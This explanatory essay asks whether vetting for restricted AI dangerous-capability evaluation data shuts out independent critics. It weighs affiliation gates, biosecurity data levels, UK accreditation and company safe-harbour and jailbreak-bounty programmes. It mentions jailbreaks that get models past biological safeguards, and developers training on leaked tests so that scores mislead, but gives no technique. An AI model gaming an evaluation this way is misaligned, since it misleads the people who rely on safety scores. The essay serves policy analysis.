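# Whether vetting for restricted AI evaluation data excludes independent critics

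## Restricted evaluation data, its gates and the people who may be left outside

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could help someone do serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and non-profit groups run them too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

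Readers need to see what is in an AI test to judge how good it is, but its makers often publish only a description and the scores. *Restricted evaluation data* means the test questions, answer keys, prompts or transcripts that evaluators use to assess an AI system and share only with people they have approved. A *gate* is any rule or decision that determines who may receive the data, and a *gatekeeper* is the person or body that applies it. The dispute is about whom gatekeepers exclude, especially the *independent critic*, who examines an evaluation without depending on its makers, its funders or the company whose system it assesses. Independent critics have the least reason to go easy on a test, but they may also have the fewest credentials to show a gatekeeper who asks for them.

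### What evaluators hold back

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, describes an evaluation as a set of tasks for a model, and a test item as one question or problem within it. Some items have a fixed answer, and these answers make up the answer key. Others allow many good answers, so a grader (a person or another AI model) scores them using a rubric, which lists scoring levels and the criteria for each. A transcript, or log, records the prompts, the model's replies, its use of tools and sometimes its written-out reasoning during a run.

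Answer keys, rubrics, prompts and transcripts can all be sensitive. An answer key for questions about weapons contains correct information about weapons. Rubrics are a less obvious case. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) tests how much biological detail AI models give away when a risky request is presented as scholarship, history or role-play. For each of its 24 scenarios, it lists five details that would make an answer materially more specific or more useful as a procedure. That list would give someone a fair idea of what to look for. Prompts that get past a model's safeguards are sensitive because they may work again. The transcript of a failed test contains whatever the model should not have written.

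Outsiders get some information in place of the data, though it may not be much. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests whether AI agents spot biological hazards hidden in research tasks, includes two paired examples but keeps the full set of 107 evaluations under restricted access. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, proposes who should get what in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public would get the research question, an outline of the methods, a harmless sample question and the main findings. "Trusted networks" of officials, researchers and other developers would get the detailed methods. Private datasets would go only to developers, evaluators or national security bodies that need them for a decision, although a footnote says that sharing them more widely within trusted networks may sometimes be worthwhile.

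### Two reasons for secrecy

Evaluators withhold data because of *information hazard*, the risk that spreading true information will help someone cause harm, and because of *contamination*, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data, which makes its later scores misleading. The two risks call for different gates, though people often mention them together. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers both in a single clause about withholding "to avoid misuse and data contamination".

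If the worry is information hazard, the gatekeeper has to judge what the reader might do with the data and how well she would guard it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance by Canada's AI Safety Institute on the website of ISED, the country's industry department, accordingly allows sharing of weapons-related question sets only after careful vetting, and only with people who have a legitimate need to know. But *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which presents 542 prompts for checking which biological questions AI models refuse, lists the difficulty of verifying intent, as opposed to identity, among the obstacles to controlled access. Gatekeepers probably ask for an employer's name in large part because it is much easier to check than a motive.

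Contamination happens when questions reach a training set, whatever the reader's motives, so the recipient to worry about is a company that trains models. ISED points out that developers can use a released test to generate further practice material, and proposes that impartial third parties keep a large part of each test and run it themselves. A journalist who trains no models could still post the questions where a web crawler would find them, but a promise not to reproduce them deals with most of that risk, and her employer's name doesn't make the promise any stronger. An early gate, on the 2024 hazardous-knowledge test WMDP, may stop crawlers but doesn't keep people out. The test came as a password-protected download, and the copy of its instructions on the software index Ecosyste.ms shows the password next to the link.

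The two reasons for restricting access, hazard and contamination, come close to ranking applicants in opposite orders. A developer's safety team looks like a sensible recipient of hazardous material because it has the model to fix and the means to store secrets, but it is also a clear contamination risk. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge this tension. They offer BioTIER to developers, concede that access makes it possible to train for the test, and have kept back a hold-out set of prompts to detect such training. A freelance critic is a less obvious recipient of hazardous material but poses less risk of contamination. A gatekeeper who withholds harmless questions only to keep scores valid therefore has little ground for demanding a university post, and any refusal should include the reason for it.

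### One request, from form to publication

A freelance reporter with a biology degree might doubt a company's claim that its model scored as harmless on a restricted test and want to read the questions.

A reporter who wants restricted evaluation data must first find out that there is a way to request it. Some makers of the data print an email address at the end of their paper. Other access depends on a business relationship. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program*, which offers models with loosened biological safeguards rather than test data, directs would-be applicants to their account representative. A reporter who isn't a customer has no account representative, so she can drop out at this stage without having asked anyone for access.

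Applicants then fill in a form, which can be undemanding. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind BioTIER, uses one for a collection of biology papers that researchers use to test whether a model can unlearn hazardous knowledge. Applicants list their affiliations, or type "N/A" if they have none, and name every collaborator; academics also name their principal investigator. SecureBio tells them to send an email if the data has not arrived within 24 hours. Forms in other fields can ask for much more. ICPSR, a large archive of social-science data, requires the ethics board of the applicant's own institution to approve the project. The reporter has no institution and therefore no board, so her application is incomplete before anyone considers whether she is trustworthy.

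If she gets past the form, someone decides whether to grant her access. How they decide is often unclear, judging by *Transparency of Access Conditions*, a conference paper in the *International Journal of Digital Curation* on restricted research data outside AI. Its small survey found that data holders often judge requests ad hoc and by email, and that they seem rarely to spell out their criteria. She may be refused without reasons or get no reply. An *appeal*, meaning review of a refusal or a withdrawal of access by someone other than the original decision-maker, would help her at this point if one existed.

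Approval comes with conditions. SecureBio's applicants agree not to share the data with anyone beyond their listed collaborators without explicit permission. This is a small burden for a laboratory, but a reporter checks her understanding by showing material to outside experts, often ones she had not thought of when she applied, and may give up when she finds she can't. She will also want to quote a question to persuade readers that it is badly written or that its answer key is wrong. Some limit on quotation is hard to avoid if the data really is hazardous. Even Zhu and colleagues use abstract placeholders for the restricted materials and operating details when they describe their own scenarios in public. Depending on the terms she has accepted, the reporter may have to obscure her evidence in the same way or publish nothing.

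### The gates

An *affiliation test* requires the applicant to belong to a recognised institution. The plainest example is in *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which proposes controls on biological AI tools rather than test data. The proposal borrows from the customer checks banks use to prevent money laundering. In one tier, research institutions vouch for their own researchers and take responsibility for vetting them. A person no institution will vouch for has no obvious way to gain access under that tier.

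A *track-record test* requires the applicant or their organisation to have already worked in the field. Marshall and colleagues make the data in their paper available on reasonable request to "organizations with a track record in AI safety research". Read literally, that wording excludes a veteran virologist whose university has never worked on AI safety. It also excludes an independent researcher with ten years of AI safety papers, because she is not an organisation.

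With *developer approval*, the company whose system is being assessed decides who gets access or what may be published. This gate differs from the others because the company has a stake in the findings. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. They are writing about evaluation in general, where the hard things to get are usually the model and information about it.

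A *sponsor* pays for an evaluation or its data and may, but does not always, get privileged access in return. Several AI firms helped cover the cost of developing BioTIER, but Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no part in the prompts or the analysis and did not review the manuscript before submission. A sponsor can also fund the organisation that controls access. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the company's endowment of IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, to store and distribute sensitive data and software from Microsoft's own biological research in perpetuity. An endowment presumably leaves such an organisation more independent than a grant that comes up for renewal every year.

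Finally, nationality and export rules may limit access. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that the dataset's makers took legal advice and followed US export-control law, including the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. In that case, the law affected what went into a public dataset. The same regulations also restrict sharing controlled technical data with foreign nationals, so access to a restricted dataset could depend on an applicant's nationality, whatever her employer or record.

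### Three senses of independence

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the means of testing. They add that evaluators must be able to run the tests, repeat them and keep doing so over time. They warn that a person can meet some of these conditions but not others.

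In disputes about access, it helps to distinguish three kinds of independence. A critic is *institutionally* independent if she does not work for or take direction from the developer, the sponsor or the maker of the test. She is *financially* independent if her income and equipment do not come from them. She has *freedom to publish* if she can release her findings, including unwelcome ones, without their permission.

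Evaluators are often independent in one respect but not in another. A professor may answer to no company but run every experiment on computing credits that a company can withdraw. An auditor paid by a developer may have a contract that lets her publish everything. Kalkar and colleagues note that restrictions on reporting can remain when a company merely opts in to an outside evaluation, and that paid commissions can create conflicts of interest. They also describe Anthropic and OpenAI's September 2026 promise to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with employee-like privileges. This arrangement offers close access to models, but disputes over publication have already arisen.

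An affiliation test does not measure independence in any of the three senses. It would admit a developer's own staff, because they belong to a recognised institution, and reject a freelancer who lives on her savings and has no contract with anyone, even though she is independent in every sense.

### Who may be left outside, and in what sense

Four groups come up repeatedly. *Unaffiliated researchers* have the skills but no institution. *Journalists* often have an institution, but a newspaper has no ethics board or principal investigator, and their job is to publish. *Scholars in the Global South* may hold good posts at universities that a gatekeeper in Boston or London has never heard of, and export rules can also restrict their access. Designers of gates are aware of this problem. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which covers tools rather than test data, weighs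 the need for security against the need for equitable access. *Hostile critics* are people whose published views the gatekeeper or the developer dislikes. Such a critic may be a tenured professor who passes every written test but could still be refused at someone's discretion. The groups overlap, and a freelance reporter in Nairobi who has attacked a company's safety claims could belong to all four.

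"Exclude" is a slippery word here, and much of the disagreement comes from people using it for different things:

1. A written rule bars the applicant. Anyone can check this by reading the rule.
2. The gatekeeper refuses her by discretion. Only the gatekeeper's records would reveal a pattern, if such records exist.
3. She never applies, because the form looks hopeless or the legal risk frightens her. This leaves no trace at the gate at all.
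4. She gets in, on terms that prevent her from saying what she finds. In the gatekeeper's statistics she counts as a success.

There is some evidence that fear of legal action deters people, though it concerns research on AI systems, not on test data. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists the risk that researchers will face claims over copyright, contracts or terms of service. It adds that a Supreme Court ruling that may have narrowed the main US computer-fraud law has not fully dispelled their fears. It also notes that researchers can test public-facing AI systems adversarially without special access. A critic whom a company dislikes can therefore still probe its chatbot, but she cannot examine restricted test questions unless she is given access.

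A low refusal rate is weak evidence that vetting is fair, because the rate could also be low if the process were so forbidding that only insiders applied. Some exclusions are justified, since some applicants should not have the data. A *false exclusion* occurs when vetting refuses or deters an applicant who would have used the data safely and usefully. People disagree about how common false exclusions are and what the downsides of preventing them would be.

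One position is that gatekeepers should give access only to known institutions, because an institution can vouch for its people, secure the data and answer for a leak. Another is that these gates, whatever their purpose, exclude the critics most likely to find fault. A third is that a *neutral access committee*, independent of the data's owner, the developer and the applicant, should decide requests by published criteria and let applicants appeal refusals.

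## The case for admitting only known institutions

People who would admit only known institutions start from the most dangerous material. Many restricted test questions would do little harm in anyone's hands, but an answer key explaining how to make a virus spread more easily could contribute to a great many deaths. A gatekeeper could withdraw a chatbot the next morning, but she can't take back a file that strangers have copied. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recount how Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

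Supporters of admitting only known institutions also argue that a few scientists who have written some hundreds of test questions don't have the staff to investigate applicants. They can't interview an applicant's former colleagues or tell a sincere explanation from a rehearsed one. A university or government laboratory has already done some of this work by checking the applicant's degrees, supervising her lab work and making her answer to a biosafety committee. It also has secure servers and staff to run them. When it signs the access agreement, it puts its own money and reputation at risk, whereas a freelancer who leaks the file may be unable to pay a court judgment.

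Another argument for admitting only known institutions is that it is fairer to critics. A gatekeeper who assesses strangers individually has to judge their motives, and their published criticism of the developer may affect that judgment. If the gatekeeper checks only where applicants work, he doesn't need to consider their opinions, and a professor at a known institution gets access even if she despises the company.

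### Two proposals and whom they would admit

Two proposals from 2026 come close to this position. The better known is the scheme of "biosecurity data levels" in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group, sets out the levels in detail. The scheme covers only newly created data for training biological AI models, not test questions.

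| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below (the vast majority of biological data) | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or evade detection | Accreditation of the user's identity |
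| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural forms | Pre-screening |

The case for controlling viral data rests on experiments with AI models whose developers left it out of training. The protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers excluded viral proteins. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, became better at predicting which variants of the Covid virus would escape immunity after researchers gave it sequences from human-infecting viruses that its developers had withheld.

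Bloomfield and colleagues name the controls for each level but don't spell out who would pass them, referring to "legitimate" and "qualified" researchers. Data at the top two levels would sit in a *trusted research environment*, a locked computer system to which approved users bring their code and from which only checked results leave. "Researchers and institutions" would be approved through signed agreements, which leaves open whether a researcher without an institution could sign alone. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, was a little clearer in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. "Legitimate researchers should have access," she said, but nobody should post the data where no one can track who downloads it. Her objection is to anonymous access, so it would not rule out a freelancer who proves her identity.

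The scheme's support is also less specific than it may look. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the researchers endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI, after meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Endorsing such controls does not require any view about freelancers.

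Not everyone agrees that biological data should be controlled at all. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that restricting large amounts of data from AI training would probably hinder research and is impractical. Bloomfield and colleagues would answer that they would restrict only a narrow band of data and lift the restrictions on any pathogen that causes a major outbreak.

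Only part of this applies to restricted evaluation data, because the danger is different. Training data is dangerous in bulk, since a model learns from thousands of examples, and a few hundred test questions would teach it very little virology. The worry with test questions is that a human reader could find the one step she was missing, and the experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 are not evidence about that risk. The practice of sorting data by content before deciding who may see it still applies.

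Hurel and colleagues wrote the other proposal for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with Google's support. They drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Their main subject is access to closed AI models, but they include "evaluation data and results" among the things an outsider might receive, and they rate the risks of sharing them. This kind of access and simply querying a model have the lowest overall risk ratings. The risk is rated low for helping someone use a model to cause real-world harm, medium for helping someone get past its safeguards, and high only for accidental exposure. These are indicative ratings by experts, and they mostly concern what the data could reveal about a company's model. An answer key about pathogens is hazardous for a different reason, so the low rating should not be taken to cover it.

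Hurel and colleagues reject a "blanket restriction" and would let "independent researchers" qualify alongside evaluation companies, with no affiliation test. They ask for vetting of evaluators, security screening of their staff, contracts, and an assessment of each evaluator's "security posture" before access begins. A freelancer with a well-secured laptop could in principle meet these requirements, but the security assessment would probably favour applicants with an IT department and so partly act as an unwritten affiliation test.

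### What an employer's name tells a gatekeeper

The best-known reason to doubt institutional vetting is the 2001 anthrax attacks, which involved live bacteria rather than data. Letters containing anthrax spores, posted that autumn to American politicians and news organisations, killed five people and sickened 17 others. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's laboratory for infectious diseases (USAMRIID), had acted alone. Ivins would have passed any test of affiliation or track record. He died in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no trial tested the evidence.

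Some of that evidence was weaker than the government said. Investigators had traced the spores to a flask that Ivins kept, labelled RMR-1029. At the FBI's request, the National Research Council reviewed the science. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, because some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently, and investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility. The review did not assess anyone's guilt. Anyone who cites Ivins as proof that insiders are dangerous is therefore relying on the government's conclusion, which rests partly on evidence outside the review.

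A fair amount of the case against institutional vetting still holds even if Ivins was innocent. The National Research Council confirmed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and went to the Army laboratory, and later to others around the world. According to the US Department of Justice, nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it, so whoever sent the letters very probably used spores descended from a laboratory's stock.

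The Army's vetting looks poor whoever committed the crime. Lawfare reported that a panel of behavioural experts, set up under a federal judge's order, concluded that Ivins's decades of mental problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance or access to dangerous pathogens. ProPublica's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax* describes a review in which a team from Sandia found no rules at the laboratory on moving specimens between buildings. The team also cited an early 2001 study that counted 11 cases in which terrorists or other non-state operatives had obtained biological agents from legitimate culture collections.

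A gatekeeper who admits applicants because of their employer relies on vetting she hasn't seen. She assumes that someone there looked into the applicant and would have acted on what they found. For years, people had reasons to act in Ivins's case, but he kept his access.

The anthrax case doesn't establish a rate of misuse. Almost nobody except laboratory staff had access to anthrax, so nearly all suspects would be laboratory staff even if they were far more trustworthy than the public. To justify an affiliation test, a gatekeeper needs to know how much more likely unaffiliated applicants are to misuse the data than affiliated ones. No one appears to have measured this for restricted evaluation data.

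The investigation does support one part of the institutional argument, that it is useful to record who has had the material. Investigators had looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects, but once they settled on the flask, they could work from a short list of people with access to it. A good institution keeps such a record. But a gatekeeper can also keep her own list of named readers, whether or not those readers have employers.

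### How far affiliation must shift the odds

The decision can be written as a rule of thumb. Admit an applicant when the chance that admitting her leads to misuse, times the harm that misuse would do, is less than the value of her scrutiny:

*p × H < V*

Here *p* is the added chance of misuse, *H* is the harm and *V* is the value of the scrutiny. The figures below are invented. Suppose a careful outside reading of a test is worth $50,000, because it may reveal that the test is broken, and the chance of misuse is one in a million for an applicant with an institution and one in 100,000 for an applicant without one. Affiliation is then quite a strong signal, since the risk is ten times lower for applicants who have it.

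| Harm if someone misuses the data | Expected harm, affiliated applicant | Expected harm, unaffiliated applicant | Whom to admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (mild prompts) | $0.10 | $1 | Both |
| $10 billion (hazardous detail) | $10,000 | $100,000 | Only the affiliated |
| $1 trillion (catastrophic detail) | $1 million | $10 million | Neither |

With mild prompts, banning unaffiliated critics gives up $50,000 worth of scrutiny to avoid 90 cents of expected harm. With catastrophic detail, neither the professor nor an unaffiliated critic should have the data. Affiliation changes the decision only when the harm falls between $5 billion and $50 billion, a tenfold range because affiliation cuts the risk tenfold. If affiliation only halved the risk, the range would shrink to between $25 billion and $50 billion, and the affiliation test would give the wrong answer nearly everywhere else.

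By the same arithmetic, if the harm would be $10 billion, admitting an applicant breaks even when the chance of harm is one in 200,000. The affiliated applicant's chance is one in a million, so banning the unaffiliated applicant makes sense only if she is more than five times as risky. This assumes that both would do equally useful work. If an independent critic's work is worth $150,000 because she looks where insiders don't, she must be more than fifteen times as risky to justify a ban, so the tenfold difference in risk is no longer enough.

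Defenders of the affiliation test can argue that no gatekeeper can tell a 1-in-200,000 risk of misuse from a 1-in-20,000 risk, and that wrongly admitting someone can't be undone. I think this is right about the most dangerous material, and a good reason to leave a wide margin there. But the gatekeeper's estimate for a professor is just as uncertain. Defenders can also point out that risks add up. If a gatekeeper admits 1,000 readers who each pose a 1-in-100,000 risk, the chance of at least one misuse is about 1%, and the thousandth reader will hardly find anything the others missed. This is a reason to admit few people, but not to choose them all from institutions, because people with similar training and employers may well miss the same mistakes.

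A single test may contain both mild prompts and a handful of dangerous answers. A gatekeeper who sets one rule for the whole file will make it strict enough for the most dangerous material, and so refuse people who only wanted to see the rest. She can avoid much of this by splitting the file and giving each part its own rule.

On this reckoning, the claim that small teams can't investigate strangers is about cost. Suppose an identity check, references and training costing $2,000 would lower the unaffiliated applicant's chance of misuse from one in 100,000 to one in 400,000. If misuse would cause $10 billion in harm, the expected harm of admitting her drops from $100,000 to $25,000. With the cost of vetting, the total is $27,000, well under the $50,000 her scrutiny is worth. The ban would make sense only if vetting cost more than $25,000 or didn't work.

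### Accrediting the person

Britain runs checks of this kind on a large scale for government data about people and businesses. According to ADR UK, a partnership that funds research on such data, the secure service of the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has over 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active at any time. The main danger with this data is exposing private information, so the scheme is a guide to what gatekeepers can check but not to how much risk they should accept.

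The UK Statistics Authority's *Accredited Researcher Application Guidance* (2019) requires a degree with a good deal of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research. Applicants must pass a course on handling data safely, sign a declaration, agree to publish their results and let the authority put their names on a public register. Someone applying "in a private capacity" writes "none" in the organisation box, so the scheme accepted people without an institution, at least in 2019.

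ONS's *Digital Economy Act 2017*, a consultation with a closing date of 23 October 2026, proposes new criteria that keep to that approach. They would accept two years of applied research in place of a degree, and they do not list having an employer as a condition. Officials would verify each applicant's identity and approve each project separately, and applicants could appeal a refusal. The Act behind the scheme makes certain disclosures of personal information a crime, so a researcher without an employer could still be held liable. The criteria also cover people who want to see the data to review a study before publication, which is close to what an independent critic of an AI test would ask to do.

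Later in the process, though, applicants need an institution. Researchers now apply through an online account, and to open one they must give ONS the name of an organisation and an email address there. Those who don't yet meet the full criteria also need a supervisor at the same organisation. Even after accreditation, most of the UK Data Service's controlled datasets are available only to researchers who are in the UK and belong to a UK organisation that would take legal responsibility for their access, according to the service's *Apply to access ONS data*. ONS lets people work from home or an office only if their organisation has signed a connection agreement, and it confines some datasets to a safe room. A freelance statistician might therefore pass every test of competence and honesty and still be unable to use most of the UK Data Service's controlled data.

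Britain's experience is better evidence for admitting only known institutions than the anthrax letters are against it. Britain built a scheme around individuals and backed it with criminal law, yet its data holders still often want an organisation behind the applicant. Holders of restricted evaluation data have more reason to want one if they can rely only on a contract.

A secure room could replace some of what the organisation provides, since an applicant who takes no files away needs no storage of her own. Bloomfield and colleagues expect trusted research environments for biological data to be expensive, because training AI models takes enormous computing power, and they want Congress to fund a platform that small laboratories could use. Reading 500 test questions, by contrast, takes only a desk and an offline computer. The room works well for material that is dangerous in bulk but badly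 for an answer key in which a single sentence is dangerous, because any reader, including one with a university post, can remember a sentence.

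## The case that vetting filters out critics

A gatekeeper who turns down an applicant may be worried about misuse, or she may not want to hear what the applicant would say. People who distrust vetting suspect that the second happens a good deal. They also argue that a gatekeeper with no opinion about her applicants' views will still end up with friendlier readers than she would get by drawing lots. The argument goes roughly like this:

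1. Gatekeepers have reasons to prefer friendly applicants.
2. Affiliation tests and track-record tests favour insiders.
3. People who will need access again soften their criticism or keep it to themselves.
4. With fewer hostile readers, fewer faults come to light.

The argument does not need every step to be true. An impartial gatekeeper could still admit mostly insiders, and a hostile critic who gets access could still stay quiet for fear of being refused next time. But if hostile readers find no more faults than friendly ones, losing them does little harm.

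Nearly all the evidence concerns access to AI models, and some concerns research on social media. None of it comes from counting who requested restricted evaluation data and who received it.

### Why a gatekeeper might prefer friends

A developer that controls access to its own systems has the clearest motive to exclude critics. A damaging finding can bring bad headlines and lawsuits, while refusing an applicant carries almost no risk, because nobody can report what that person would have found. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, fear that AI companies will follow social media platforms, which in their view avoided bad press by limiting researchers' access. The maker of a test has a milder version of this motive, since she may have no product to protect but few people like having a stranger pick apart their work.

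However, companies also have good reasons to want to learn about problems early. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its top reward for getting past its models' biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. A company that wanted only friendly testers would be unlikely to pay strangers to get past them. But researchers who join the programme sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the reward doesn't show that OpenAI wants anyone else to know about the faults they find.

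A gatekeeper may also favour people she knows, whatever they think of her. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) found a hint of this in journal editing. They checked whether 80 academics who had edited papers on social media for *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals had ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through funding, collaboration or employment. An author was a recent or current co-author of the editor in 11% of the papers handled by editors with such ties, and in none of those handled by editors without them. But the 11% comes to about half a dozen papers, and editors with company ties may just know more people.

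### The safe-harbour study

The main evidence that AI companies choose their own critics comes from Longpre and 22 co-authors, who use *safe harbour* to mean a company's promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. In early 2024 they reviewed the policies of seven companies, taking one leading system from each, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney v6. They recorded whether each company met a list of criteria fully, partly or not at all, and linked to the evidence where they had it. The review and the systems it covered are now out of date.

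| What the authors looked for | Had it | Had it in part |
|---|---|---|
| A programme giving researchers access | OpenAI, Meta | Anthropic |
| A legal safe harbour that extends beyond security research | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere |
| A detailed account of how the company enforces its rules | OpenAI, Anthropic | None |
| Reasons for blocking or penalising a user | None | Google, Inflection |
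| A way to appeal | OpenAI, Inflection, Midjourney | None |

Meta qualified on researcher access because it had released its model for download. (The paper's table also credits Cohere with some researcher access, but its appendix doesn't.)

There was little independent review of applications. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a later brief by six of the 2024 paper's authors, reports that companies generally chose the participants in their access programmes themselves. According to the 2024 paper, the programmes often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected. In a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, some of its authors wrote that only a relatively small group, chosen by the companies, had legal permission to test the risks of models already in public use.

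Everyone else worked under terms of service that banned most of the useful experiments, including *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Even for these, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so she could follow every rule and learn afterwards that the company didn't consider her protected.

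Longpre and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts in the course of public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check how many cases there were or what the researchers had been doing. They do identify Reid Southen, an artist who showed with the psychologist Gary Marcus that Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Each suspension cost him money because the company gave no refunds, and Midjourney made it harder to open a new account by blocking credit cards and email addresses.

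The charge of favouritism has the weakest support. It rests on informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who had a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programmes. Applicants without connections might never hear back. The authors concede that this may be partly due to a backlog of applications and too few staff to read them. They also admit that their sample is skewed, because it leaves out people who were too frightened to do such research or who never had access. That omission probably makes deterrence look rarer than it was, but it doesn't strengthen the claim about OpenAI.

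Much of what the study found is consistent with rules that are strict but impartial. An automated filter will flag someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot for weapons instructions, whatever she thinks of the company. According to the study, OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, which is some evidence that it wasn't targeting critics. The evidence against Midjourney is stronger. The study reports that Midjourney changed its terms to add penalties for research into copyright problems, and those terms warned users who infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You". The penalties target one line of criticism, although a company that expects lawsuits could also have a legal motive for them.

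### What companies have changed since

OpenAI read a draft of the paper and, before it was published, widened its safe harbour to cover some academic research on model safety. Anthropic later began paying for jailbreaks that worked across high-risk subjects, including chemical and biological weapons. But in February 2025, Klyman and colleagues found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that Anthropic gave safety researchers $1,000 or more in free use of its models but still applied its standard usage policies.

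The most direct response to the study came in January 2026 from HackerOne (2026), a company that runs *bug bounties*, programs that pay people for reporting flaws. It published an *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that its corporate customers can adopt. A company that does so exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service, agrees not to sue, and promises to speak up for the researcher if someone else sues. The statement doesn't cover account suspensions or appeals, so a researcher could be safe from a lawsuit and still lose the account she works with. HackerOne's announcement named no company that had adopted the statement.

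Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 keeps the "final and sole discretion" wording, but adds that the company will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its guidelines. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which researchers can report to a separate email address. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities, but asks them to say nothing until they have its written confirmation.

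The public bounty for safety problems that OpenAI opened in March also excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI runs private campaigns for some kinds of harm, such as biological risk, and researchers must apply to join them. It also has a network of outside testers. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI chooses the members through applications and assigns them work at its discretion, in some cases as little as five to ten hours a year.

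One of these private campaigns resembles restricted evaluation data more closely than anything in the 2024 study. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) challenged researchers to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions. OpenAI invited "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and reviewed new applicants. The non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, the model's answers, the findings and any communications. A participant who thought the five questions were badly chosen could presumably have told OpenAI, but not the public. OpenAI asks applicants to the programme that replaced it in July for their name, affiliation and experience. It doesn't say how it weighs the answers, so unaffiliated applicants can't tell whether their lack of affiliation will rule them out.

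The threat of legal action has eased somewhat for people who test public models, but OpenAI still decides who takes part in testing on the most hazardous subjects and what they may publish.

### Insiders are not always friends

An affiliation test favours people who belong to an institution, but it filters out critics only if they are less likely than other applicants to belong to one, and many critics hold university posts. The safe-harbour study has 23 authors, 20 of whom list a university. They accused leading AI companies of deterring research, and nearly all of them would have passed the strictest affiliation test. But Southen, the only author whose suspensions they describe, lists no affiliation.

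The effect of vetting on critics depends heavily on where they work. Suppose 100 people apply for access to a test, 60 of them friendly to its makers and 40 hostile, and the gatekeeper decides whom to admit based only on whether they have an institutional affiliation.

| Where the critics work | Friendly applicants admitted | Critics admitted | Critics' share of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly freelance | 54 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 16% |
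| Mostly at universities | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 40% |

The gatekeeper is equally impartial in both rows. If critics are mostly freelance, her rule cuts their share from 40% to 16%. If critics hold posts as often as everyone else, their share stays at 40%, although the rule still keeps out four hostile freelancers and six friendly ones.

Track-record tests look more likely to filter out critics, because people often need access to build a record. Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied 1,210 authors in social media research and found that only 21% had a detectable company tie, but almost all of those with six or more papers on social media in the leading journals had one. A gatekeeper in that field who asked for a long list of prominent publications would therefore mostly admit people who had worked with the platforms or taken their money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say it is unclear whether companies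 sought out successful researchers or helped to make them successful. A tie also doesn't make a researcher friendly to the company, though it does make her less independent in the financial or institutional sense.

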